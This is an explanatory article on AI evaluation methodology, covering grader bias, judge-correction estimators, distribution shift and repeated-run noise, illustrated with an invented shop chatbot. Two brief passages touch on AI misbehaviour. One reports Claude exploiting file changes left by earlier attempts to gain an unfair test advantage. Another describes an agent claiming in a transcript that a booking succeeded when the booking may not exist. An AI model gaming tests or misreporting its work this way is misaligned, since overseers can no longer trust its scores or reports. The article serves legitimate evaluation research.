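# Choosing AI evaluation methods that stay reliable under noisy deployment conditions

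## What an evaluation measures and how field conditions disturb it

To evaluate an AI system, testers give it a set of inputs, grade the outputs and turn the grades into a score. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a product, and buyers and regulators use them to judge whether a system is fit for a job. Most testing happens before release, on inputs the developer collected and machines the developer controls. In real use, customers send inputs the developer didn't anticipate, graders make errors that didn't occur in the laboratory, and the computing set-up adds further variation. Under these conditions, a score can stay very steady even when it is far from the system's true performance.

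Take an online shop whose chat assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The shop wants to know what share of customer conversations the assistant resolves correctly. (The shop and its figures are invented.)

### The parts of an evaluation method

An evaluation method is a procedure for measuring a system. It has four parts: the quantity to be measured, the sample of inputs, the grader and the scoring rule.

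Evaluations often define what they measure too loosely. "Correctly resolved" could mean that the assistant told the customer the refund was on its way, or that the refund arrived. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript of a test from its outcome. An agent (a system that uses software tools over many steps) may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

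The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates two kinds of accuracy that evaluators often report as one. In NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its publication AI 800-3, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of test questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider pool of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because the test questions are only a sample from that pool, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the pool. The shop has little interest in the particular conversations in its test set, so it wants something closer to generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy may not reflect performance with real customers if staff wrote unusually tidy test questions, because the pool of similar questions would be tidy too.

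The result therefore depends on which inputs are sampled. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. This is sensible for finding and fixing faults, but the shop can't use such a sample to estimate the share of all conversations that go well. For that, it has to sample its traffic at random.

The grader is whatever decides whether an output is good. Its sensitivity is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs it rejects.

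The scoring rule turns grades into a number, and different rules give very different numbers from the same grades. Suppose the assistant succeeds in 75% of independent attempts at a task. The chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. Anthropic recommends measuring whether all attempts succeed when users expect the same good behaviour every time, as the shop's users do.

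### The families of method

Evaluation methods differ most visibly in where their grades come from. Exact checks apply a fixed rule, such as a unit test (a small program that tests other code) or a match with a stored answer. They are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed several such faults and gave the model a less restrictive software set-up, it scored 95%.

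Model judges are language models that grade another system's outputs, usually against written criteria. They can grade open-ended conversation, but their verdicts can change from run to run, and developers have to check them against human grades. Developers usually do this with a calibration set, a small set of outputs that both people and the judge have graded. Statisticians can also use this set to correct the judge's score. In human review, trained staff or experts grade the outputs. This is slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree with one another.

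User signals are traces customers leave, such as a thumbs-down, a complaint or a second message about the same problem. They come from real use, but only a few customers leave them, and they lean towards severe cases. In a randomised field trial (an A/B test), the shop randomly assigns customers to two versions of the assistant and compares what happens to them. Such trials measure outcomes directly, but they take days or weeks, need enough traffic and cover only versions that the shop is willing to put in front of customers. Some estimates need no labels (grades for the new outputs). An analyst infers the share of correct answers from, for example, the system's own confidence or how often several models agree. This takes little effort, but it relies entirely on the assumption that confidence or agreement is related to correctness in use as it was in the laboratory.

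### Random error and bias

Precision is how little an estimate varies when someone repeats the measurement. The term covers both repeatability and reproducibility, which NIST (1994) distinguishes. Repeatability is agreement between measurements made with the same procedure, observer and instrument over a short time. Reproducibility is agreement after some of those conditions have changed. If a model judge returns the same score three times in one afternoon, those scores are evidence only of repeatability.

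The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. For a share p estimated from n independently drawn conversations, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. The standard deviation of such a count is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions, so chance could easily produce a lead of two, even if each model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated.

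Bias is the gap between a method's average result and the true value. More data does not remove it. Suppose the assistant truly resolves 80% of conversations, and the shop can measure this in two ways:

- A model judge grades 900 conversations. It accepts every good one, but also half of the bad ones, so on average it passes 80 + 10 = 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/900), or 1 point, and the bias is 10 points.
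- Staff review 100 conversations drawn at random and, let us suppose, make no systematic errors. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, and the bias is zero.

To compare them, statisticians use the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between result and truth. The error of any single result is its distance from the method's own average plus the distance of that average from the truth. After squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average cancel out, and what remains is an identity:

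mean squared error = bias² + variance

where the variance is the square of the standard error. For the judge this gives 10² + 1² = 101, and for the staff 0² + 4² = 16. Taking square roots, the judge is typically off by about 10 points and the staff by 4. The judge's 95% interval runs from roughly 88% to 92% and leaves out the true value altogether. If the shop pays for four times as many judged conversations, the mean squared error falls from 101 to 100.25. With its 1-point standard error, the judge would win only if its bias were below √15, a little under 4 points.

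Squaring is a convention that weights large errors heavily. The comparison also assumes that the shop wants to know how good a version is. If it only wants to know which of two versions is better, it can tolerate some bias. For versions that truly resolve 60% and 80%, this judge's scores would be about 80% and 90%, which halves the gap but keeps the order.

Pollsters had the same problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that the Delphi-Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week and still overestimated first-dose vaccination among US adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021, while a panel of about 1,000 people tracked the official figures. A simple random sample of 250,000 would have a standard error of about 0.1 points. *Missing data as data* expresses such a loss as an "effective sample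 size", the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. By that measure, a survey that is off by 17 points on a share near one half is only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The survey was wrong because of who answered it. Thumbs-up ratings have the same weakness, and a lenient judge does comparable damage through its grading.

### What changes in the field

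A distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build or check a method and the cases that come up in deployment. Unanticipated inputs are the simplest form. Suppose the shop's test set covers refunds, cancellations and requests for a human agent, and the assistant resolves 80% of them. Then a product is recalled, and questions about the recall make up a quarter of all conversations. The assistant resolves only 40% of these, so its true resolution rate drops to 70%. Even with a perfect grader, the test score stays at 80% because the test set contains no questions about recalls.

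Shifts can also disturb grading when the topics stay the same. In a prevalence shift, the share of good outputs changes but the grader's error rates do not. In a grader shift, the error rates change because the inputs are new to the grader or because someone altered the grader, such as by switching to a newer version of the judge model. The table uses the judge from the example above, which accepts every good conversation throughout.

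| Situation | Truly resolved | Bad conversations the judge accepts | Judge's score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the shop checked the judge | 80% | 50% | 90% | +10 |
| Prevalence shift | 60% | 50% | 80% | +20 |
| Grader shift | 80% | 75% | 95% | +15 |
| Both together | 60% | 75% | 90% | +30 |

The last row is worrying because the assistant has become much worse but the score has not changed. A shop also cannot measure its judge's bias once and keep subtracting 10 points, because a shift in prevalence doubles the bias even though the judge has not changed.

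A method is more robust the less its error grows when the conditions it assumes fail. Staff who read 100 fresh conversations would see their standard error rise from 4 points to about 5 when the true share falls to 60%, provided they can still recognise a bad conversation. The judge's error triples under the conditions in the last row.

Measurement noise is variation in a score that does not come from the quality of the system. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the evaluation uses one particular sample of questions. The total variance is the sum of the two. Asking each question many times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise, but only adding questions reduces data noise. The balance between them differs by task. NIST compared two sets of reasoning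 problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On questions about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question and varied more between questions. On questions about logical validity, they were less consistent on each question and varied less between questions.

The computing set-up also adds noise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, sent the same questions to the same openly available models through different hosting companies. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or cut-off answers, and one did not receive the setting that controls how much the model reasons. For this comparison, Epoch counted errors from the hosts as wrong answers. Such faults mostly lower scores, so they add bias as well as noise, and repeating the test through the same host will not reveal the bias. On shared machines, if leftover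 files or a lack of memory affect many attempts at once, the attempts are no longer independent, and the standard-error formula above overstates the precision. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the recorded file changes from earlier attempts.

The evaluator's own choices belong here as well. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the choice of model judge and the wording of its instructions as sources of variance in their own right. In simplified form, the variance of a score is

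(variance between conversations)/N + (variance between judges)/M

for N conversations and M judges. With a single judge, a larger N shrinks only the left-hand term. The usual confidence interval leaves out the right-hand term, so it becomes narrower and contains the true value less and less often. Whether one calls a judge's leniency noise or bias depends on what one imagines repeating: for a shop that always uses the same judge it is bias, and across all the judges the shop might have picked it is random error. Averaging over several judges helps with their differences. It does nothing about a mistake they share, and Messing accordingly leaves the correctness of judges to outside evidence such as human labels.

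### The population is part of the claim

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that, for a system in use, the deployment conditions define the population to which an evaluation claim applies. Distribution shift is therefore more than a nuisance that spoils an otherwise sound result, and a score is incomplete without a stated population.

California has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements, when automated driving stops and a person takes over. Each company picks its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, so a low disengagement rate may reflect a good car or easy streets. Crash reports alone don't give a crash rate, because they don't count the miles driven. One study of the operator Waymo included that mileage, 7.14 million miles without a human at the wheel, and compared the crashes with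 human benchmarks. Lin and colleagues hold that the comparison still depends on matching places, road types and driving conditions.

The shop can make the same mistake with complaints. If complaints rise from 200 in November to 300 in December while conversations double from 10,000 to 20,000, the complaint rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, even though the higher count looks like a decline in quality. And if December's customers were mostly asking about delivery dates, even the rates cover different kinds of requests. Lin and colleagues offer an argument and no new measurements, and they leave open how well their proposals carry over from driving to other fields. But the core of their argument is ordinary sampling logic, which holds that a random sample supports conclusions about the population it came from.

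Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, reach a similar position from law and measurement theory. They use the term external validity for whether evidence extends to the people, circumstances, periods and working routines in which an institution will rely on a system. In one of their examples, a system detected diabetic eye disease in photographs with high sensitivity and specificity, judged against ophthalmologists. They accept this as good evidence that the system can detect the disease in such photographs. Evidence from a particular clinic is needed to show that the system can guide referrals there, with that clinic's patients and image quality.

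Field reliability is how closely a method's results match what people find when the system is in real use, so establishing it requires observations from that use. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's ARIA programme therefore adds field testing with human users to ordinary model tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

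For the shop, a complete claim might be that the assistant resolved 80% of the conversations private customers opened in English in September, give or take 8 percentage points, based on 100 randomly selected conversations that staff reviewed and checked against refund and order records. If the shop opens the assistant to business customers in November, the claim will still be true of September, but the shop will need to sample business customers' conversations to estimate the resolution rate for them.

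## What theory says about trading precision for robustness

Statisticians studied the tradeoff between precision and robustness long before anyone evaluated a language model. The textbook example is the choice between the mean and the median, for which simple formulas give both the precision lost by choosing the median and the robustness gained.

### Mean against median

Suppose n measurements follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The mean and the median both estimate its centre. The variance of the mean is σ²/n. In a large sample, the variance of the median is 1/(4nf²), where f is the height of the curve at the centre. The median therefore varies less from sample to sample when more of the measurements fall near the centre. Here f = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the median's variance is πσ²/(2n). The mean's variance is 2/π, or about 64%, of the median's, a ratio known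 as the median's relative efficiency. It takes about 157 measurements for the median to be as precise as the mean of 100.

The median makes up for its lower precision when some measurements are wrong. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of observations that, if corrupted, can push the estimate arbitrarily far off. It is 0% for the mean, because one extreme value is enough, and 50% for the median. *Development of robust X-bar charts with unequal sample sizes* (2022), a paper on the charts of sample averages that factories use to monitor production, gives a simulated example. Its samples had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and adding 100 to a single observation seriously biased the ordinary estimates. In a sample of ten, such an error moves the mean by 10, or one standard deviation.

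Less crude errors can matter too. In 1960 the statistician John Tukey compared two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the mean deviation (the average distance from the centre). On normal data, the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation, as Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014) recount in *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference*. Tukey then replaced a small share of the data with observations from a normal distribution three times as wide. With less than 1% of such observations, the mean deviation was already more efficient, which surprised most statisticians of the time. The paper's formulas put the crossover at about 0.18%. The standard deviation is so fragile because its precision depends on fourth powers of distances from the centre, so an observation three times as far out counts 81 times as much.

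Tukey's figure applies to measures of spread. For estimates of the center, about 10% of the observations in the same mixture must come from the wider distribution before the median becomes more precise than the mean. The precision lost in exchange for robustness also varies between methods. Gini's mean difference, the average distance between all pairs of observations, is 98% as efficient as the standard deviation on normal data and more efficient when extreme values are moderately more common. But its breakdown point is still zero, so a single absurd entry can ruin the estimate.

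A robust estimator may also measure a different quantity from the estimator it replaces. Suppose the online shop's staff spend 2 minutes on each of nine conversations and 40 minutes on a tenth. The mean is 5.8 minutes and the median is 2. The median is the better summary if someone forgot to stop the clock. But if the customer really needed 40 minutes, the shop has to pay for them, and the median doesn't reflect that cost.

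The median is nearly useless for pass-or-fail grades because it is "pass" whenever more than half the outputs pass. A lenient model judge also misgrades a steady share of all outputs, which is a different problem from a few extreme values. Evaluators have to estimate that error to remove it.

### Correcting a judge through its error rates

Let θ be the true share of good outputs and p the share that the judge passes. A judge with sensitivity q1 and specificity q0 passes a good output with probability q1 and a bad one with probability 1 − q0. Its pass rate is therefore

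p = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges, estimating q0 and q1 from a calibration set.

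The shop's lenient judge passes every good output (q1 = 1) and fails only half of the bad ones (q0 = 0.5). The formula corrects its 90% pass rate to (0.9 + 0.5 − 1)/0.5 = 80%, which is the true rate. Under the shop's prevalence shift, the judge's pass rate is 80%, and the formula correctly gives 60%. If the grader shifts as well, the judge's pass rate returns to 90%, and the formula with the old specificity gives 80% although the true rate is 60%.

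The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is the gap between the judge's pass rate on good outputs and its pass rate on bad ones. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with quality. Dividing by it magnifies every random error. At q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9 the gap is 0.6, and one point of error in the pass rate becomes 1.7 points in the corrected score. With n judged outputs, and with m1 good and m0 bad outputs in the calibration set, the variance is approximately

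[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1]/(q0 + q1 − 1)²

Making more judge calls shrinks only the term with n. The other two terms depend on human labels and make up nearly all of the uncertainty when the number of judge calls is large.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction by simulating this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates, with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels each time. The usual 95% interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at all 21 rates.

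They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, to estimate how often each of six models wins. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, but it did not always improve the ranking. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw scores reproduced the exact human ranking in none of 100 random splits of the data, and the corrected scores reproduced it in 37. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores were right in 86 splits and the corrected scores in 46. GPT-4.1's raw scores already put the models in nearly the right order, and estimating error rates from a tenth of the data added noise that outweighed the reduction in bias. When 40% of the data was used for calibration, the corrected scores matched the human ranking in 75 splits and the raw scores in 61.

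### Correcting a judge through its average error

Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, skips the error rates. The analyst computes how far the judge's pass rate exceeds the human pass rate on the calibration set and subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate in the field. If P is the judge's pass rate on the calibration set and H the human one, the estimate is

p − (P − H)

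If the judge passes 60% of the calibration set and people pass 50%, the correction is 10 points. A field pass rate of 63% then becomes 53%.

This estimate involves no division, so it doesn't magnify the noise. With unlimited judge calls, its variance is the variance of the judge's individual errors divided by the number of labels. If the true rate is 50%, the judge with q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9 wrongly passes 15% of all outputs and wrongly fails 5%. Counting a wrong pass as +1 and a wrong fail as −1, the variance of its errors is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. The variance of the human verdicts is 0.25, so the shop gets a slightly more precise estimate from the same number of labels by using them to correct this judge than by simply averaging them.

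Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, also examine a tuned variant, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only as far as it helps:

H + λ(p − P)

The analyst chooses the weight λ to minimise the variance. At λ = 0 the estimate is the human pass rate on the calibration set, and at λ = 1 it is the ordinary prediction-powered inference estimate. With unlimited judge calls, the best λ is θ(1 − θ)(q0 + q1 − 1)/(p(1 − p)), which is 0.625 in the example. Chen and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail grades and a calibration set that is a random part of the population, no standard estimator is more precise in large samples than the tuned variant.

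### Two theorems that seem to clash

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from the tuned variant of prediction-powered inference. With only 20 human labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased because it divides by a quantity that was poorly estimated.

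Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend Rogan-Gladen. They simulated field data with a true rate of 50% and calibration sets with true rates from 25% to 75%, keeping the judge's error rates constant. Of the estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased.

A little algebra shows why both are right. The equation for the judge's pass rate holds on the calibration set too, where it reads P = (q0 + q1 − 1)H + (1 − q0). Subtracting it from the equation for the field gives p − P = (q0 + q1 − 1)(θ − H), and therefore

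θ = H + (p − P)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

The Rogan-Gladen correction, ordinary prediction-powered inference and the tuned variant all start from the old human pass rate and add λ times the change in the judge's pass rate. For Rogan-Gladen, λ = 1/(q0 + q1 − 1). For the example judge, λ is 0.625 in the tuned variant, 1 in ordinary prediction-powered inference and 1.67 in Rogan-Gladen.

Chen and colleagues assume that the calibration set is a random sample of the population, so the judge's pass rates p and P differ only by chance. Any fixed λ then gives an unbiased estimate, but a large λ multiplies the chance difference, which is why Rogan-Gladen gives the noisiest estimate.

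In Lee and colleagues' case, the share of good outputs has really changed, but p − P reflects only part of the change because the judge is imperfect. If the true rate falls by 25 points, the pass rate of a judge with a gap of 0.6 falls by only 15. Dividing this 15-point fall by 0.6 recovers the full 25 points, which a λ of 1 or less cannot do.

The disagreement is therefore about what stays unchanged between the calibration set and the field:

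- The raw pass rate needs no calibration set, but it is right only if wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out in the field.
- Prediction-powered inference needs the judge's average error to stay the same.
- The tuned variant, with unlimited judge calls, needs the verdicts to keep their meaning: among outputs the judge passes, and among those it fails, the shares of truly good ones must not change.
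- Rogan-Gladen needs sensitivity and specificity to stay the same.

Chen and colleagues leave shifts between calibration and deployment to future work, so their theorem doesn't cover the case that concerns Lee and colleagues. The choice of method also affects how to collect labels. Lee and colleagues suggest including more good or more bad outputs in the calibration set, depending on which of the judge's error rates contributes more uncertainty. This narrows the Rogan-Gladen interval, but it would bias prediction-powered inference unless the analyst reweighted the labels, because the calibration set would no longer be a random sample.

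### How much precision real judges add

If the shop has to pay people to label a calibration set, it could instead have them grade a random sample from the field. Lee and colleagues compare these two uses of the same number of labels, assuming unlimited judge calls. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the Rogan-Gladen estimate can have the smaller variance only if both exceed about 85%. At 90%, it has the smaller variance for true rates between about 17% and 83%. Outside that range, human labels alone give a more precise estimate because they vary so little.

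On Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, an early open model, none of the seven judges tested achieved lower variance after correction than human-only labelling, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini, one of the same seven judges, did beat human-only labelling when the task was to estimate GPT-4's win rate. The advantage evidently depends on the task as well as the judge.

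Both results concern the Rogan-Gladen estimator. If the calibration set is drawn at random from the field, the tuned variant does at least as well in large samples as human labels alone, because λ can shrink towards zero when the judge is poor. With unlimited judge calls, the tuned variant's variance is θ(1 − θ)(1 − r²)/m, where m is the number of human labels and r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones.

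That guarantee is of little use if r is small. Chen and colleagues tested two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used a tenth of the votes, between 41 and 49, for calibration. Their estimates of sensitivity and specificity imply that the judge lowers the variance by about 2% for the weakest combination of judge and opponent and by about 22% for the strongest. The 90% intervals of the tuned variant were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Those of Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost uninformative even when they contain the true value. The textbook formula gives a width of about 25 points for the same number of human votes without a judge, so the judges brought no visible gain at this sample size.

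Both papers treat human votes as the truth. Voters choose between two answers partly by taste, so some of the measured disagreement may come from differences between voters.

### Four methods under three conditions

The formulas also give each method's error when its assumption fails. The table shows the root-mean-square error in percentage points for the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, assuming a true rate in the field of 50%, 200 human labels and unlimited judge calls. In the prevalence shift case, 75% of the outputs in the old calibration set were good. In the grader shift case, the judge's specificity has fallen to 0.5 since calibration.

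| Method | No shift | Prevalence shift | Grader shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 fresh human labels from the field | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Raw judge | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, old calibration set | 3.1 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, old calibration set | 4.6 | 5.8 | 17.2 |

Prediction-powered inference is the most precise of the four methods when there is no shift, but it is slightly worse than the raw judge under prevalence shift. On a calibration set with 75% good outputs, this judge passes 0.9 × 75 + 0.3 × 25 = 75%, which matches the human pass rate. Its wrong passes and wrong fails cancel, so its average error is zero and the method doesn't correct the judge's field pass rate, which is 10 points too high. Rogan-Gladen doesn't have this bias. Its error rises from 4.6 to 5.8 points only because the calibration set now contains 50 bad outputs instead of 100, which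 makes the estimate of specificity noisier.

Under grader shift, the order reverses and prediction-powered inference has the smaller error. The judge's pass rate in the field rises from 60% to 70% with no change in the system. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 10-point bias measured before the shift and gives 60%. Rogan-Gladen assumes the 10-point rise understates a real improvement, so it divides the rise by 0.6 and gives 66.7%.

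The tuned variant shows the trade-off even more clearly. With no shift, its error is 2.8 points, the smallest of all. Under grader shift, the error is 6.8 points because the variant gives the judge less weight. Under prevalence shift, it is 16.2 points, worse than using the raw judge, because the variant relies on an outdated human pass rate. The analyst chose λ to reduce random error by a fraction of a point, but that choice also determined which shift would do the most harm.

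No formula can determine from old labels alone whether a change in the pass rate comes from the true rate or from the judge. A rise from 60% to 70% could mean that the true rate rose from 50% to 66.7% while the judge stayed stable, or that the true rate stayed the same while the judge's specificity dropped to 0.5. Calling a correction robust is therefore incomplete without saying which change it withstands. Rogan-Gladen is robust to prevalence shift but not to grader shift, much as Gini's mean difference withstands slightly heavier tails but fails when there is a single extreme value.

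Fresh random labels from the field protect against both changes because they don't depend on the judge's past behaviour. They require a random draw and reviewers who can recognise a bad output. The shop can keep using the judge and still get this protection. If it recalibrates with its 200 fresh labels, prediction-powered inference has an error of 3.1 points under prevalence shift and 3.6 under grader shift. The tuned variant has errors of 2.8 and 3.2, both lower than with the labels alone.

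Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) state the general principle in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* that if the human labels come from the target population, prediction-powered inference remains unbiased however badly the predictor fits that population. A poor fit only reduces precision. They also use these labels to improve the predictor. Grading the predictor on the same labels would bias the estimate, so they divide the labels into groups, adjust the predictor on all groups but one, and measure its remaining error on the group left out, repeating this until each group has been left out once. Their final estimator weights the original predictor and the adjustment separately, and in large samples it is at least as precise as human labels alone.

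### Changed inputs and reweighting

Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.8 on short conversations and 0.4 on long ones, its sensitivity is 0.9 on both, and the assistant resolves half of the conversations of each length. If three quarters of the calibration conversations were short, the judge's overall specificity in calibration was 0.7. If only a quarter of the field conversations are short, it drops to 0.5. The change in the mix of conversations alone produces the grader shift shown in the table.

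When the change in the inputs is known, an analyst can sometimes repair the old calibration set by reweighting it. Each labelled case gets the weight

w(x) = (frequency of inputs like x in the field)/(frequency of inputs like x in the calibration set)

and the analyst averages the judge's errors with these weights. In the example, short conversations get a weight of 1/3 and long ones a weight of 3. The judge overstates the true rate by 5 points on short conversations and by 25 on long ones. The unweighted average error is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 25 = 10 points, and the weighted one is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 25 = 20 points, which is the right correction for the field.

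Reweighting reduces the error of prediction-powered inference under this shift from 10.5 points to about 5.7, while fresh labels would reduce it to 3.5. Reweighting leaves a larger error because the 50 long conversations now carry three quarters of the weight. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of labels as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this rule, the 200 labels are worth about 86 equally weighted ones.

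The method assumes covariate shift, which means that the inputs change but the judge's errors on any given kind of input stay the same. It also needs some labelled examples of every kind of input that occurs in deployment. If customers start asking about a product recall and the calibration set contains no such questions, the weight's denominator is zero, and the old labels contain no information about how the judge handles them.

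Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, simulated prediction-powered inference under distribution shift. Without reweighting, the confidence intervals contained the truth less often as the samples grew, because the random error shrank but the bias did not. Under a pure covariate shift, reweighting with the exact weights, which nobody has in practice, brought coverage close to the nominal level. When the relation between the proxy measurement and the truth also changed between settings, some bias remained whatever the weights.

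They correct the proxy estimate and widen its interval using the bias found in earlier settings. They compare proxy and true results in those settings, estimate the mean and variance of the leftover bias, then subtract the mean from the new estimate and add the variance to its squared standard error. They tried this on online comments from 25 publications, using a text classifier as the proxy for human toxicity labels. The share of publications in which the proxy interval overlapped the human-label interval rose from 64% to 96%. Overlap is a lenient test, since two intervals can overlap even when one of them misses the true value. The proxy interval's average width rose from 0.5 to 1.3 times that of the human-label interval, so the widened interval was less informative than direct labelling. It is still useful where no labels exist yet, provided the new setting resembles the old ones.

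### Intervals for single scores

The same difficulty affects conformal prediction, which puts an interval around a judge's score for a single output. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) both apply it to model judges. In the simplest version, the analyst takes 99 outputs that both people and the judge have scored from 1 to 5, and sorts the absolute differences between the two scores. For a 90% interval, the analyst picks the 90th smallest difference. If it is 1, a new judge score of 4 becomes the interval from 3 to 5.

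The guarantee does not require a normal distribution or a model of the judge. If the new output comes from the same source as the 99 others, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking, so it is no larger than the 90th smallest of theirs at least 90% of the time. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together does not change their joint distribution. The 90% is an average over all outputs, so coverage may be much lower for unusual kinds of output.

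*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* checked its intervals on 20 random half-and-half splits of the same data. Random splitting makes the two halves exchangeable, so this is a sound check of the procedure but gives no evidence about coverage after a shift. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points to weighted and adaptive versions for shifted data, and the weighted ones rely on the same frequency ratio w(x).

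For a single feature such as length, the ratio is easy to estimate. It is harder for whole texts, because almost no conversation occurs twice and two collections differ in many ways. Suppose old and new conversations differ in five independent features, each as strongly as in the length example. Each adjustment reduces the effective number of labels by the same factor, so the 200 labels that were worth 86 after one adjustment are worth about three after five. Most of these features, such as a new product name or a seasonal greeting, may have no effect on the judge's errors, but adjusting for them still reduces the effective number of labels.

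*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes the failure of existing reweighting methods on high-dimensional text to this sort of "information overload". Its method reduces each input to a small set of features chosen to explain the judge's errors, and reweights only on those. In the paper's tests, coverage was closer to the nominal level than with other calibration methods when the judged model, the way of producing responses or the topic changed. The theoretical guarantee applies to the chosen features, so if the shop reweights on length and topic and the judge starts making errors on sarcastic text, the weights will not correct for the change.

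## What repeated runs show about measurement noise

The corrections above deal with grading errors, but a score can change even when the grader, the system and the tasks stay the same. Evaluators measure this variation by running the same test several times. Because every run uses the same tasks, the choice of tasks doesn't contribute to the differences between runs. Evaluators can also change only one part of the computing set-up between runs, such as the memory limit, to measure its effect.

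Repeated runs matter most for agents, because each step builds on the ones before it. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that when models only had to make the right software calls in a single turn, scores varied little between reruns and changed more when the prompt changed. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) covers longer jobs across several business applications. On one of its tasks, the same model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the software started from an identical state each time.

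### Ten runs of the same agents

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three openly available models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported software problems that an agent has to fix so that unit tests pass. They tested each model with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results) and two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next words. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

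Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. The standard deviation is more useful because the gap between the best and worst runs grows with the number of runs. For ten draws from a normal distribution, this gap averages about 3.1 standard deviations.

The runs still differed at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word. Rounding errors depend on how the hardware groups its calculations, and they can change a word, which can change what an agent does next. In two zero-temperature runs, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) while planning a change to the web framework Django. Then one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the second solved the task.

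A lower temperature can also change what the test measures. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this may only move the variance from runs to questions. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs is 1/6. At zero temperature, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4, and averaging over repeated runs no longer reduces the total variance.

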